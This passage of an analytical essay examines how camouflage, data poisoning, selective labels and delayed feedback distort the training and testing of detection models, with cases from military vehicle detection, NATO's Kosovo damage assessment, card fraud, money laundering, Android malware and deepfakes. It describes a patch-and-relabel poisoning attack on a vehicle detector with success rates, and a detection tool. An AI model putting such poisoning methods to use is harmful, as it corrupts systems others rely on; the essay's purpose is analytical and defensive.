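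The limit assumes that the developer has only the mixed examples. A patrol could find out which labels are true by looking under a few tarpaulins. But the adversary's job is easier when real examples are scarce. Fokkinga and colleagues' smaller training set had eight real pictures of each vehicle, so eight false ones would have been enough to match the true labels for one vehicle, while making up only about 6% of the enlarged set.

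Practical attacks on military detectors have so far been much clumsier. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) collected 1,456 pictures of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They poisoned part of the training set by adding a patch and changing the labels to "military truck", so that the trained detector would call anything in a patched picture a truck. The table shows the most successful patch size at each level of poisoning for the YOLOv10 detector. The last column gives the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on clean pictures.

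| Training pictures poisoned | Patched test cases misclassified as trucks | F1 on clean pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 10.0% | 87.9 |
| 30% | 39.4% | 79.9 |
| 40% | 49.5% | 69.1 |

The attack worked about half the time when the attacker controlled 40% of the training data, but by then the detector had become visibly worse at ordinary detection. It also misidentified many vehicles in clean pictures as trucks, often at a similar or higher rate than in patched ones. Liezenga and colleagues therefore suspect that the false labels caused most of the errors and that the patch had little effect. Anyone who inspected the data by hand, or tested the detector on correctly labelled pictures, could have noticed the problem, but a developer whose test pictures came from the same poisoned source might not have.

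These results don't prove that military detectors are safe from poisoning. Researchers have developed stealthier attacks on models that only classify images, which corrupt less data and leave the labels unchanged, but this experiment didn't test those attacks on a detector.

Liezenga and colleagues also built a tool, AutoDetect, to find patched pictures before training. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. Because the network was trained on ordinary photographs, it reconstructs an unusual patch badly. AutoDetect averages the reconstruction error in every 25-by-25-pixel square and flags a picture if the error in its worst square is much higher than in a set of clean pictures. Given one patched and one clean military picture, it rated the patched one as more suspicious about 94% of the time.

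That result holds for patches of 25 by 25 pixels. In a test on a general photo collection, the same settings could not distinguish pictures with 10 by 10 patches from clean ones. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such small patches can poison a model effectively, yet a 10 by 10 patch produced the 39.4% in the table, the highest success rate at that level of poisoning. The success rates were erratic, so this may be chance, but it is a reason not to ignore small patches.

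The tests also used equal numbers of clean and patched pictures. If AutoDetect caught 95% of patched pictures and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, it would flag about 59 pictures in a collection of 1,000 with 10 patched, and only 9 or 10 of those flagged would be patched. A person could still check 59 pictures much faster than 1,000. To set the tool up, the developer also needs some pictures known to be clean, although 99 were enough for the military collection.

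AutoDetect checks only the pictures, not their labels, so it cannot find a false label on an unaltered picture. An army can cause such labels without access to the dataset by hiding its trucks well enough to fool the enemy's annotators.

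## How does evidence of a model's errors get lost?

People who use a detector trained on false labels could still discover its mistakes if they later found out what was at each site. In the running example, the owner has camouflaged 100 vehicles, and the detector reports 45 of them along with 45 empty sites. Patrols to all 90 reported sites would reveal the false alarms but none of the 55 missed vehicles, which are among the 910 sites that nobody has a reason to visit. A bank's records have the same gap when customers don't report a fraud that the bank's model missed.

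An analyst who sees only the patrols' results may make the detector worse while trying to improve it. If the scores again follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, raising the threshold by one standard deviation would cut the list to about 13 vehicles and 4 empty sites. Patrols would then confirm about three reports in four instead of one in two, but they would not notice that recall had dropped from 45% to 13%.

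### Outcomes that depend on earlier decisions

Labels are selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and uses bail as one example. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return to court. Court records therefore can't show what the jailed defendants would have done, but a model that advises judges has to make predictions about them too.

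In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes encountering this problem at a company that wanted a model to assess small loans. If an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed whether the officer's decision was right, but there was no repayment record to check if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved.

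Suppose there are 1,000 applicants, and the model would lend to 150 whom the officers turned away. If all 150 would have defaulted, the model makes 150 more mistakes than the officers on these cases. If all would have repaid, it makes 150 fewer. These cases could therefore shift the comparison of error rates across all 1,000 applicants by anywhere from 15 percentage points in the officers' favour to 15 in the model's. The range would be just as wide with ten times as many applicants and the same share of such cases. A paper by Ben-Michael and colleagues, which D'Amour explains, proves that nobody can narrow such a range without further assumptions or further data. A trial that randomly assigns cases to two different ways of deciding can provide such data, since each makes it possible to observe some outcomes that the other doesn't.

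Statisticians often correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting it, so that a case with a one-in-five chance of entering the sample counts as five cases. This works if every kind of case had some chance of entering and the records include everything that influenced selection. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers under assumptions like these, but only partial answers when a judge saw something missing from the records, such as a defendant's behaviour in court.

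*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) reports that standard corrections often fail even when the records are complete. This can happen, for example, if the patrols never visit an unreported site, because the sample then contains no such site to give extra weight. The paper proposes using the experts' decisions as labels where they consistently agree. That is reasonable if the experts agree because they are right, but if every analyst overlooks the same kind of net, it would turn their shared mistakes into training data.

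Lakkaraju and colleagues' own method, contraction, uses differences in leniency between judges to compare a model with a stricter judge on recorded outcomes alone. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, 18 of whom fail to return, and a stricter judge releases 70 of 100 similar defendants, 12 of whom fail to return. The model ranks the lenient judge's 90 by risk, and the researchers remove the 20 it ranks as riskiest. If 10 of the 18 who failed to return are among those 20, the model would have released 70 people with only 8 failures, compared with the stricter judge's 12.

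Contraction requires the judges to have similar cases, which is a reasonable assumption if cases are assigned at random. It also can't assess a model that would release more people than the most lenient judge did. An army could use it to compare detectors only if one of its units had investigated many more sites than the others.

### Confidence without skill

People who learn from selective outcomes can become confident without becoming accurate. Einhorn and Hogarth (1981) summarise their 1978 formal model of this in *Behavioral Decision Theory*. In the model, the feedback a person receives depends on the quality of their judgment, but also on how many candidates would succeed anyway, how many the person accepts, and whether acceptance itself helps them succeed.

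If 160 of 200 applicants could do a job, an interviewer with no skill who hires 50 of them will see about 40 do well, a success rate of 80%. About 120 of the 150 rejected applicants would have done well too, but they work elsewhere, so the interviewer doesn't find out. If the company's training turns five of the ten weak recruits into good ones, the success rate rises to 90% and the interviewer looks even better. Einhorn and Hogarth found that people could acquire and keep unjustified confidence under a wide range of conditions.

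Accidents occasionally reveal the missing outcomes. In 1979, the Texas legislature required a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of their interviews. *Belief in the unstructured interview* reports that by the end of their training and a further year of practice, these students did not differ meaningfully from their classmates in grades, clinical performance, honours or drop-out rates. Fifty students are too few to rule out a small difference, but without the legislature's order, the school would have had no evidence about how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

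The patrols' results can mislead an analyst in the same way. If half the sites in a region hold vehicles, a detector that reports sites at random would have a precision of 50%, the same as the detector in the example after the owner uses camouflage.

### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) analyzes how much worse a learner does when it receives feedback only on the cases it accepts. The learner sees one apple at a time and either tastes or discards it. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner only finds out about the first. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a spam filter, which learns from the messages it lets through because users often don't check the ones it blocks. For the vehicle detector, tasting an apple corresponds to reporting a site and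 having a patrol sent there.

An example from Raman and colleagues, adapted here to vehicles, shows why it matters which predictions get feedback. Suppose that vehicles always stand in one kind of place, such as under a certain type of bridge, but the analyst doesn't know which of many kinds it is. With feedback on every site, the analyst could report no vehicles until the first miss revealed the hiding place, and would make no other mistakes, however many sites followed.

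Suppose vehicles stand in only one kind of place, and an analyst gets feedback only on the sites she reports. If she reports nothing, she never learns where the vehicles are, but each wrong guess is a false alarm. Raman and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes then grows in proportion to √T, where T is the number of sites. If vehicles instead stand everywhere except in one kind of place, she can report every site until the first false alarm reveals the exception, so one-sided feedback does no harm.

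Helmbold and colleagues also found a general way to cope, which Raman and colleagues describe. It starts with a method that, with full feedback, makes at most M₊ false alarms and M₋ misses. The learner follows this method, except that when the method would discard an apple, the learner sometimes tastes it anyway, with probability p. Over T apples, these extra tastings cause at most pT false alarms on average. They also catch misses. It takes about 1/p misses before a tasting catches one, so learning from M₋ of them costs about M₋/p mistakes. The total is

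M₊ + pT + M₋/p.

This is smallest when p = √(M₋/T), which gives M₊ + 2√(TM₋).

If M₊ and M₋ are both 10, a learner with full feedback makes at most 20 mistakes, no matter how many apples it sees. With one-sided feedback, the limit is 210 mistakes for 1,000 apples and 2,010 for 100,000. The limit on the error rate still falls, from 21% to about 2%, but only because the learner keeps tasting apples it expects to be bad.

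*Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it judges the apples. For some problems, the number of mistakes then has a fixed limit or grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of apples. But the paper classifies the problem of the single hiding place as still hard, with mistakes growing roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of apples.

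These results assume that tasting an apple reveals whether it was good. But a patrol that reaches a bombed site a month later may find a wreck, a dummy or nothing, and still be unable to tell what was there when the bomb fell.

### NATO's count of tanks in Kosovo

A battle damage assessment is a military's estimate of what its strikes hit and destroyed. NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999 is a useful case because NATO sent a team to inspect the sites afterwards. Its targets in Kosovo included tanks and artillery of the mostly Serbian Yugoslav army. People chose the targets without learned models, but they faced camouflage and decoys too. Thomas (2000), in *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority*, writes that Serbian troops would let reconnaissance flights see real vehicles and then replace them with fakes. One type of fake, an old tractor with a telephone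 pole for a gun, could pass for a tank from 15,000 feet.

When the bombing ended in June, the Pentagon estimated that it had hit 120 tanks and self-propelled guns, which are tracked artillery that looks like tanks from the air. NATO's figure was 110 tanks. In July, a team of 35 experts visited 429 locations, and NATO published the results in September. The Independent's *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence* gives the outcome for 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns.

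| Finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Team found a wreck beyond repair | 26 |
| Other sources supported the pilot's report | 67 |
| Report duplicated another | 19 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |
| Target was a decoy | 9 |
| Total | 181 |

Removing the 19 duplicates leaves 162 reports. NATO counted 93 of them (26 + 67) as hits on real vehicles, which is 57%. If the 60 unresolved reports were also real hits, the total would be 153, or 94%. The gap of 37 percentage points is the share of reports that nobody could resolve, just as the borrowers whom the officers refused set the width of the lending model's range.

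Of the 102 resolved reports, 93 (91%) were right, but that rate holds for all the reports only if the 60 unresolved strikes went as well as the others. Misses probably make up a larger share of the unresolved reports, because a bomb that missed leaves no wreck and causes no second explosion for a camera to record. The unresolved reports could also include a hit on a tank that the Serbs towed away in April. Air & Space Forces Association's *Newsweek and the 14 Tanks* (2000) takes the optimistic view that all 60 were probably successful strikes.

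The lower end of the range may also be too high. NATO accepted a pilot's report if one other source supported it, such as cockpit video, a satellite picture or the account of another airman directing the attack. A second source adds little if it can make the same mistake, and a convincing dummy looks like a tank both to a pilot and in an image. Counting only the 26 wrecks would reduce the share of proven hits to 16%.

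Estimates of how many decoys NATO hit also vary. Rebecca Grant, in the Air & Space Forces Association's *True Blue* (2000), reports 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes on all kinds of mobile targets. Thomas cites a trade magazine's report that 3,000 precision weapons had produced 500 hits on decoys. The figures count different things, but NATO could also have missed decoys, because it recorded a decoy only if somebody recognised it as one.

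These shares describe the strikes that pilots reported, so they correspond to precision. Calculating recall would require the number of tanks in Kosovo, which General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, estimated at 350. By that estimate, NATO hit about a quarter of them. Pilots could not report tanks they never saw under the trees, and the survey team went to places named in pilots' reports.

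If NATO had invaded, soldiers could have died because of a wrong count. Thomas points out that between July and September, Clark's figures fell by 17 tanks and 57 armored personnel carriers, close to the strength of two reinforced infantry battalions. Troops who relied on the earlier count would have met those battalions unexpectedly.

### The dispute over 14 tanks

In May 2000, Newsweek reported that NATO had destroyed only 14 tanks and accused the US Air Force of suppressing the evidence. Grant's article and *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Army, both compare the rival counts.

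| Source | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armored personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| Newsweek, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

The Air & Space Forces Association replies that Newsweek had obtained a working draft from one part of the investigation. The team that wrote it was studying how well the bombs had worked and listed only equipment that was still there. The team had found 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns, which make up the 26 wrecks NATO had already announced. Newsweek and NATO therefore agree on the wrecks but disagree about whether to count the other 67 strikes.

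The Serbian figure of 13 tanks came from General Nebojsa Pavkovic, who also claimed that his side shot down 47 NATO planes. Nardulli and colleagues report that NATO lost two aircraft to enemy fire. The survey team also found one more tank wreck than Pavkovic had admitted losing, not counting self-propelled guns.

It is less clear what happened to the vehicles in the other 67 strikes. The Air Force says the Serbs removed them. When the assessment team arrived, some sites had gone three months without a visit, and the most recent strikes were four weeks old. Grant writes that the Serbs used about a hundred heavy transporters to take tanks away. General John Corley, who led the assessment, said his team had found extensive evidence of removal.

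Nardulli and colleagues doubt that the Serbs removed many wrecks. They write that the Yugoslav army had few heavy transporters and no clear reason to expose its crews to air attack by moving vehicles that were beyond repair. They also report that the survey team found no drag marks, but The Independent's account of NATO's briefing lists tracks from dragged tanks among the evidence.

Both sides had an interest in the answer. Grant had advised the Air Force on its analysis of the campaign, and she wrote in her article that a low count would help those who argue that only ground troops can defeat an army. The Army paid for the study by Nardulli and colleagues.

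Yugoslavia's annual weapons declarations, required by an arms control agreement, provided further evidence. Its declared tanks fell from 1,025 at the start of 1999 to 1,016 a year later. This drop of nine is hard to reconcile with heavy losses, but it is also smaller than the 14 wrecked tanks the survey team had found. Yugoslavia may have declared falsely or replaced some of its losses. Nardulli and colleagues caution that such data can't replace a damage assessment, and a damaged tank awaiting repair would still appear in the total.

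Phil Haun, who flew A-10 attack aircraft in the campaign, returned to six of his strike sites in 2010 and describes two of them in *Attacking Fielded Forces* (Haun, 2019). At the first, he had fired a missile at what he identified as a self-propelled gun. Two local men confirmed that it had burned to the ground and said that either the Serbs or NATO's peacekeepers had towed away the other damaged vehicles. After reviewing all his strikes, Haun concludes that the Serbs abandoned only the equipment he hit in the last days of the war.

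At the second site, Haun saw no vehicles. He inferred that a long metal building held tanks because muddy tracks led to it from earthworks like those that protect tanks. After the attack, the building burned with pale yellowish-green smoke. The day before, pilots from his squadron had seen the same kind of smoke when they attacked a building that 20 military vehicles had reportedly entered. But when Haun visited the second site, witnesses did not corroborate his inference. He calls his evidence anecdotal and biased, partly because unexploded bombs kept him away from the areas where the Serbs had placed many of their decoys.

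Part of the dispute is over what NATO counted as a successful strike. According to Nardulli and colleagues, a strike counted if an aircraft had dropped a weapon on what appeared to be a valid target and a second source confirmed it, so the vehicle didn't have to be destroyed. Many of the 67 vehicles could have had a broken track or no damage at all, and then driven home. This would explain the shortage of wrecks without a cover-up or a large towing operation, and it seems the most likely explanation for a good part of the gap.

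### Removed wrecks, staged damage and closed sites

An enemy can distort a damage assessment in several ways, some of which raise the count of successful strikes while others lower it. In an invented example, an army reports 100 separate strikes. Sixty hit real vehicles and left wrecks, and 40 hit decoys or nothing. Inspectors then visit the sites and count a strike as a success if they find a wreck.

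| What the enemy does | What the inspectors find | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 wrecks | 60% |
| Removes 30 wrecks | 30 wrecks | 30% |
| Puts burnt-out vehicles at 20 of the other sites | 80 wrecks | 80% |
| Closes 50 sites, 30 of which hold wrecks | 30 wrecks at 50 sites | Between 30% and 80% |

Removing wrecks lowers the count and makes the strikes look less successful than they were, whether an army does it to deceive or only to recover spare parts. Grant notes that clearing damaged equipment from a battlefield is standard practice everywhere.

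Staged damage makes the strikes look more successful than they were. The accounts of Kosovo don't establish that the Serbs faked damage for inspectors to find, but Thomas reports that journalists saw rusted tanks with broken parts among the decoys. An inspector could mistake one of those for a tank hit in a recent strike. A fire or a second explosion at a dummy could also persuade a pilot that a bomb had destroyed a real tank.

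Closing sites to inspectors leaves the true rate uncertain, and letting the enemy choose which sites to open also biases the estimate. The Serbs could film their undamaged vehicles leaving Kosovo, but Thomas notes that NATO's team did not visit Serbia, where any towed wrecks would have gone. Delay has a similar effect because evidence from the early strikes disappears first. According to Grant, NATO had validated hits on only 11 tanks by 30 April, more than five weeks into the campaign, so most of the 93 hits came later.

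An enemy that combines these methods can keep the total correct while falsifying individual results. If it removes 30 wrecks and puts burnt-out vehicles at 30 of the other sites, the inspectors will still find 60 wrecks and calculate the correct success rate of 60%. But they will have recorded the wrong result for 60 of the 100 strikes.

### What a model would learn from the results

People can doubt a success rate, but a training algorithm treats each recorded result as correct. Suppose a model had chosen the targets in Kosovo and its developers wanted to retrain it on the 162 separate reports. They would have to decide what to do with the 60 unresolved ones.

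If the developers labelled all 60 examples "not a tank", they would have 69 with that label, including the nine decoys, and up to 60 could be false. The model might then learn to ignore real tanks, especially those that the Serbs had time to remove. If the developers labelled all 60 "tank", up to 60 of the 153 "tank" labels could be false, and the model might learn to report any decoys among them as tanks. Leaving out the 60 would avoid these false labels, but the remaining examples would overrepresent strikes that left lasting evidence, such as those late in the war.

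Better sensors would reduce the number of unresolved strikes. Haun writes that in Afghanistan in 2004, his aircraft's new camera was so sharp that he could often tell a man from a woman by their walk. But a sharper picture of a strike gives no information about targets that nobody noticed.

Retraining on the patrols' results from the running example could do lasting damage even if every patrol reported truthfully. The patrols confirm 45 vehicles and 45 false alarms. If the developers assume that the 910 unreported sites are empty, they will mislabel the 55 camouflaged vehicles there. Those errors make up only 6% of the 910 labels but affect more than half of all the camouflaged vehicles, so the detector may learn that a net usually means an empty site.

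A test on the same records would show this damage as an improvement. A detector that reported only the 45 confirmed vehicles would score 100% for both precision and recall, although its true recall would be 45%. A better detector that also found the other 55 would score 45% for precision, because the test would count those 55 as false alarms.

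## Do the same failures appear in fraud, malware and forged media?

When a bank's model misses fraud on stolen cards, many cardholders notice and complain, which gives the bank feedback that NATO's inspectors in Kosovo lacked. Money launderers, malware authors and makers of forged videos also gain when a model is wrong, but their successes are discovered less often. These fields allow a rough comparison because each has an adversary, but they differ in the quality of their labels and the speed of feedback.

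### Card fraud and its victims

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2018) describe a system like the one their industrial partner runs. Fixed rules first block obviously fraudulent payments. A model then scores the payments that went through, and investigators phone the holders of the highest-scoring cards to ask whether they made the purchases. Customers report further frauds when they find unfamiliar charges on their statements. If nobody disputes a payment within a certain number of days, the system stores it as genuine and later trains the model on it.

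Suppose criminals commit 1,000 frauds. The model catches 600, customers report 300 of the other 400, and the system stores the remaining 100 as genuine. The records then show 900 frauds, so the model's measured recall is 600/900, or 67%, although its true recall is 60%. If customers reported none, the records would show only the 600 frauds the model caught, and its measured recall would be 100%.

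The false labels also affect training. Fraud makes up about 0.2% of payments in Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' data, so 1,000 frauds would occur among roughly half a million payments. The 100 mislabelled frauds are a negligible share of the payments stored as genuine, but they are 10% of all frauds. Without complaints, the model would learn to treat 40% of frauds as normal purchases.

Complaints take time to arrive. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the delays at Ant International, a payments company. Of the fraud labels the company had received by late October for payments made in April and May 2026, 66% had arrived within 30 days of the payment, 86% within 60 and 94% within 90. The table applies these delays to the 300 complaints and assumes that investigators immediately confirm the 600 frauds the model catches.

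| Time of measurement | Complaints received | Frauds on record | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0 | 600 | 100% |
| After 30 days | 197 | 797 | 75% |
| After 60 days | 257 | 857 | 70% |
| After 90 days | 282 | 882 | 68% |
| After the last complaint | 300 | 900 | 67% |

The model will always appear to perform best in the most recent month, because reports of the frauds it missed arrive last. Measured recall always stays above the true 60%, because nobody reports the remaining 100 frauds.

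Statisticians can try to allow for unrecorded frauds. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) uses positive-unlabelled learning, as Israel's Lavender program may have done, and assumes that every fraud has the same chance of going unrecorded. If that were true, measured recall would be about right, because the same share of the model's catches and misses would go unrecorded. In the example, however, the chance is zero for the 600 frauds the model caught and 25% for the 400 it missed.

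Late labels can also make precision look too low. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes flagged accounts that were missing from an online platform's list of known fraudsters on the day of the test. The platform later banned many of them in connection with other fraud cases. A test that relied on the list would have counted those accounts as false alarms.

How long a bank waits for fraud labels depends on what it counts as confirmation. In the card system that *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) examines, the operator had blocked 1% of defrauded cards an hour after the first fraud, 30% after a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. Ant International's delays are longer, partly because its figures include chargebacks, in which a bank reverses a disputed payment. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls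 the wait for labels a "blind period" and estimates that six months or more can pass between noticing a possible problem and confirming it.

Fraud can change much faster than that. In the payment data used by *SR-Fraud* (2026), confirmed frauds rose from 90 one week to 235 the next, then fell to 103. A bank that retrained its model only after 30 days of complaints would not have adapted in time for the worst week.

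*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves that past records alone can't guarantee a model's current performance. Suppose a bank automatically approves 10,000 payments today and has no labels for them yet. Its records today would be the same whether none or all of those payments were fraudulent. It's very unlikely that all of them were, but to rule that out the bank has to assume something about how quickly fraud can change, and its old labels can't prove that assumption.

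### A hundred cards a day

Investigators could shorten the wait by phoning more customers, but they have little time. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues' larger dataset contains more than 54 million payments over ten months, or about 180,000 a day. The researchers judge a model mainly by the share of defrauded cards among the 100 they assume investigators can check each day. If only 50 cards are defrauded on a given day, a perfect model scores 50%, and one that finds 40 of them scores 40%.

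The 100 checks provide recent labels but only for suspicious cards, while the other labels are older and cover all kinds of payments. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on each set and averaged the two models' scores. On both of their datasets, this produced more precise alerts than training a single model on all the labels, where the many old labels outweighed the few recent ones. The model trained only on the investigators' checks was good at picking out the riskiest cards but by far the worst at ranking payments in general, because its training data included few ordinary ones.

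They also tried weighting, the standard correction for selective labels, but it made the alerts less precise. Investigators check the payments most likely to be fraudulent, so weighting reduced the influence of the examples the model most needed. Weighting did work when the researchers selected payments at random from those above €500.

Newer models are still limited by how many payments a company can act on. Ant International intervenes in only 0.5% of payments, to avoid inconveniencing honest customers. Han and colleagues' model, trained with all the available labels, placed 28% of recorded fraud in the company's digital-wallet business within that 0.5%, 14% in its small-merchant business and 10% in its shopping business. That is about 19 to 57 times what random selection would capture, but most recorded fraud still falls outside the limit. The company's loss rate was 37.9% lower with the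 model than with its previous system under the same limit.

### Money laundering, where nobody complains

Launderers move the proceeds of crime through accounts until the money appears legitimate. The sender and the receiver usually both want the payment to go through, so neither reports it. A bank that suspects laundering files a report with the authorities. According to *Beyond Defensive Reporting* (2026), developers typically train models to predict these reports instead of confirmed crimes. The label therefore records a suspicion, much as Lavender's labels recorded intelligence officers' judgments.

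Östman, Callisen and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at the Swedish banks Handelsbanken and Swedbank, explain in *AMLgentex* why banks so rarely learn whether their suspicions of money laundering were correct. A conviction would confirm a bank's report, but the bank seldom hears of one promptly, if at all, and launderers may have changed their methods in the meantime. Investigators may also report a customer only as a precaution, or wrongly close a case. Privacy rules limit what banks can tell one another, even though a single laundering scheme can run through several banks.

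American banks have had a similar problem. ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022) summarises an audit which found that law enforcement agencies largely did not collect data on how they used the reports or whether the reports affected cases. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which collects the reports, therefore couldn't give banks comprehensive feedback. In the fraud example, a bank in this position would never get past the first row of the table. It would be even worse off, because nobody would have confirmed the 600 catches either.

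Nobody can directly measure how much missing labels harm detection without knowing the true labels, so Östman and colleagues simulated 100,000 accounts at 12 banks, with 1,850 accounts involved in laundering, and hid some of the labels from the models. Detection got worse as they hid more. Models that analyse the network of payments between accounts did best overall and gained the most from additional labels. With 60% of the labels, average precision was close to 15% at recall above 60%, the range the researchers considered useful, which means that roughly one flagged account in seven was involved in laundering.

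We can infer little about real banks from the 15%, because Östman and colleagues deliberately tuned the simulation to be hard. The decline as labels disappear is more informative, but it may understate the problem because the simulated launderers did not learn from being caught. Real launderers can adjust to a bank's monitoring, just as applicants in the strategic classification model adjusted by buying coaching.

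Recent methods try to avoid treating unlabeled accounts as legitimate. In *MINT* (2026), if developers estimate that 1% of accounts are illicit, each unverified account counts during training as 1% illicit and 99% legitimate. This estimate matters a great deal, and it has to come from a source other than the labels, because in one of the paper's datasets only 1,004 of 1.8 million accounts are labeled illicit. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) describes learning from labels as "almost infeasible" in this field and presents a method that searches for unusual patterns without them. This removes false labels from training, but someone still has to determine whether an unusual pattern is a crime.

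Investigators' time is also scarce in money laundering detection. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) describes the number of alerts staff can review as the main constraint on any monitoring system, and adds that confirmed reports arrive months after the event.

### Malware and tests that mixed up the years

Malware detection has better labels, because a security firm can keep a suspicious file and examine it again later. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of the published success in detecting malicious Android apps came from the way researchers had tested their models. By the late 2010s, the published scores were so high that the problem looked almost solved.

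Researchers retested two well-known malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Earlier studies usually split their apps into training and test sets at random, so a detector could train on an app from 2016 and be tested on one from 2014. Malware also comes in families of closely related programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each family in the training set. In real use, a detector has to catch malware from families that did not exist when its developers trained it.

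The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split, 90% malware | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Random split, 10% malware | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–2016, 10% malware | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Keeping the apps in time order lowered DREBIN's F1 score by 0.33 and MaMaDroid's by 0.51. The share of malware in the test also matters. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the correct time order but made 90% of the training and test apps malware, the detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96. A program that called every app malicious would score about the same, 0.95, because its precision would be 90% and its recall 100%.

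A third mistake was to take harmless and malicious apps from different years. A detector can then do well by recognising features of a newer version of Android, without learning anything about malware. Of the three detectors that Pendlebury and colleagues compared, MaMaDroid had the highest published score, but it came last in the realistic test, which corrected these mistakes, behind DREBIN and a deep-learning model that scored 0.64.

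These low scores come from detectors that nobody updated for two years, so they reflect the lack of updates as well as the difficulty of the task. The extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024), finds that performance may remain inconsistent over time even with retraining. Deng, citing a 2025 study of malware detection among other work, adds that tests can underestimate the harm if they assume instant labels when analysts have a queue of cases to examine.

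The experiment also doesn't show how much of the decline came from evasion. Some malware authors change their programs to escape detection, but Android and ordinary apps changed over those two years too.

Even the realistic test had imperfect labels. Pendlebury and colleagues counted an app as harmless if no antivirus scanner on the VirusTotal service flagged it, and as malicious if at least four did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they sampled from. Earlier research had found that scanners' verdicts settle after about a year, so the researchers avoided recent apps. But a malicious app that every scanner still missed would be labelled harmless, just as a bank records an undisputed fraud as a genuine payment.

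### Forged media from the internet

In *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether detectors of AI-generated media work on what people encounter online. They gathered 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024. Most came from users of TrueMedia.org, a free service where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could submit suspicious material. Others were X posts that users had flagged as possibly manipulated. The collection covers 88 websites and 52 languages.

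Seven people labelled each item by tracing its original source, consulting fact-checkers and looking for signs of AI generation. They discarded items they couldn't decide on. When the team's leader rechecked a sample, the leader's label differed from the original one for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio and 9% of images, though it was much rarer for one label to be "real" and the other "fake".

The researchers report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The first two columns show the average AUC of three freely available detectors for each kind of media.

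| | Older benchmarks | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best free detector after retraining | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

Detectors that had been nearly perfect performed close to chance. Chandra and colleagues put the average fall at 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual video scores they list give a fall of about 41%. The test was harder than a random sample of online media would have been, because people submit material when they can't tell whether it is real, but discarding the undecided items probably made it easier.

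The high commercial score for audio needs particular caution because some of the labels used to test commercial products depended partly on commercial detectors. When the team could not trace a recording's source, it labelled the recording fake only if people could hear signs of forgery and at least two of these detectors also classified it as fake.

The fall in scores could have two causes. New generators leave different traces from the ones a detector learned, even when their users aren't trying to evade it. Forgers may also deliberately alter their work to escape detection. To separate these effects, a researcher would need fakes from old generators, fakes from new ones, and fakes from the same new ones altered to evade the detector. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the new generators, and comparing the last two would show the effect of evasion. Deepfake-Eval-2024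 can't support the second comparison because its material comes from the internet, with no record of whether the makers intended to evade detection.

Two of the free video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, than on other videos. The gap shrank to 5.4% after the detectors were trained on part of the new collection, so most of that weakness came from unfamiliar material. Retrained audio detectors had another weakness unrelated to evasion, as they were about 7% less accurate on languages other than English.

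Retraining didn't help with videos in which somebody had altered an object, a place or a body instead of a face. Their gap was 17.4% before retraining and 35.5% afterwards. The detectors' designers had assumed that forgers change faces. A forger who edits a background may just want a different background, so this failure too could have happened without any attempt to evade detection.

The collection is now two years old, and generators have changed since. In *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026) still call detection across different generators the central unsolved problem. They describe an arms race in which the traces left by generators keep changing, and websites alter those traces further by compressing uploaded files. Public denials are also unreliable feedback, because a person caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake.

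### Do better conditions mean better detection?
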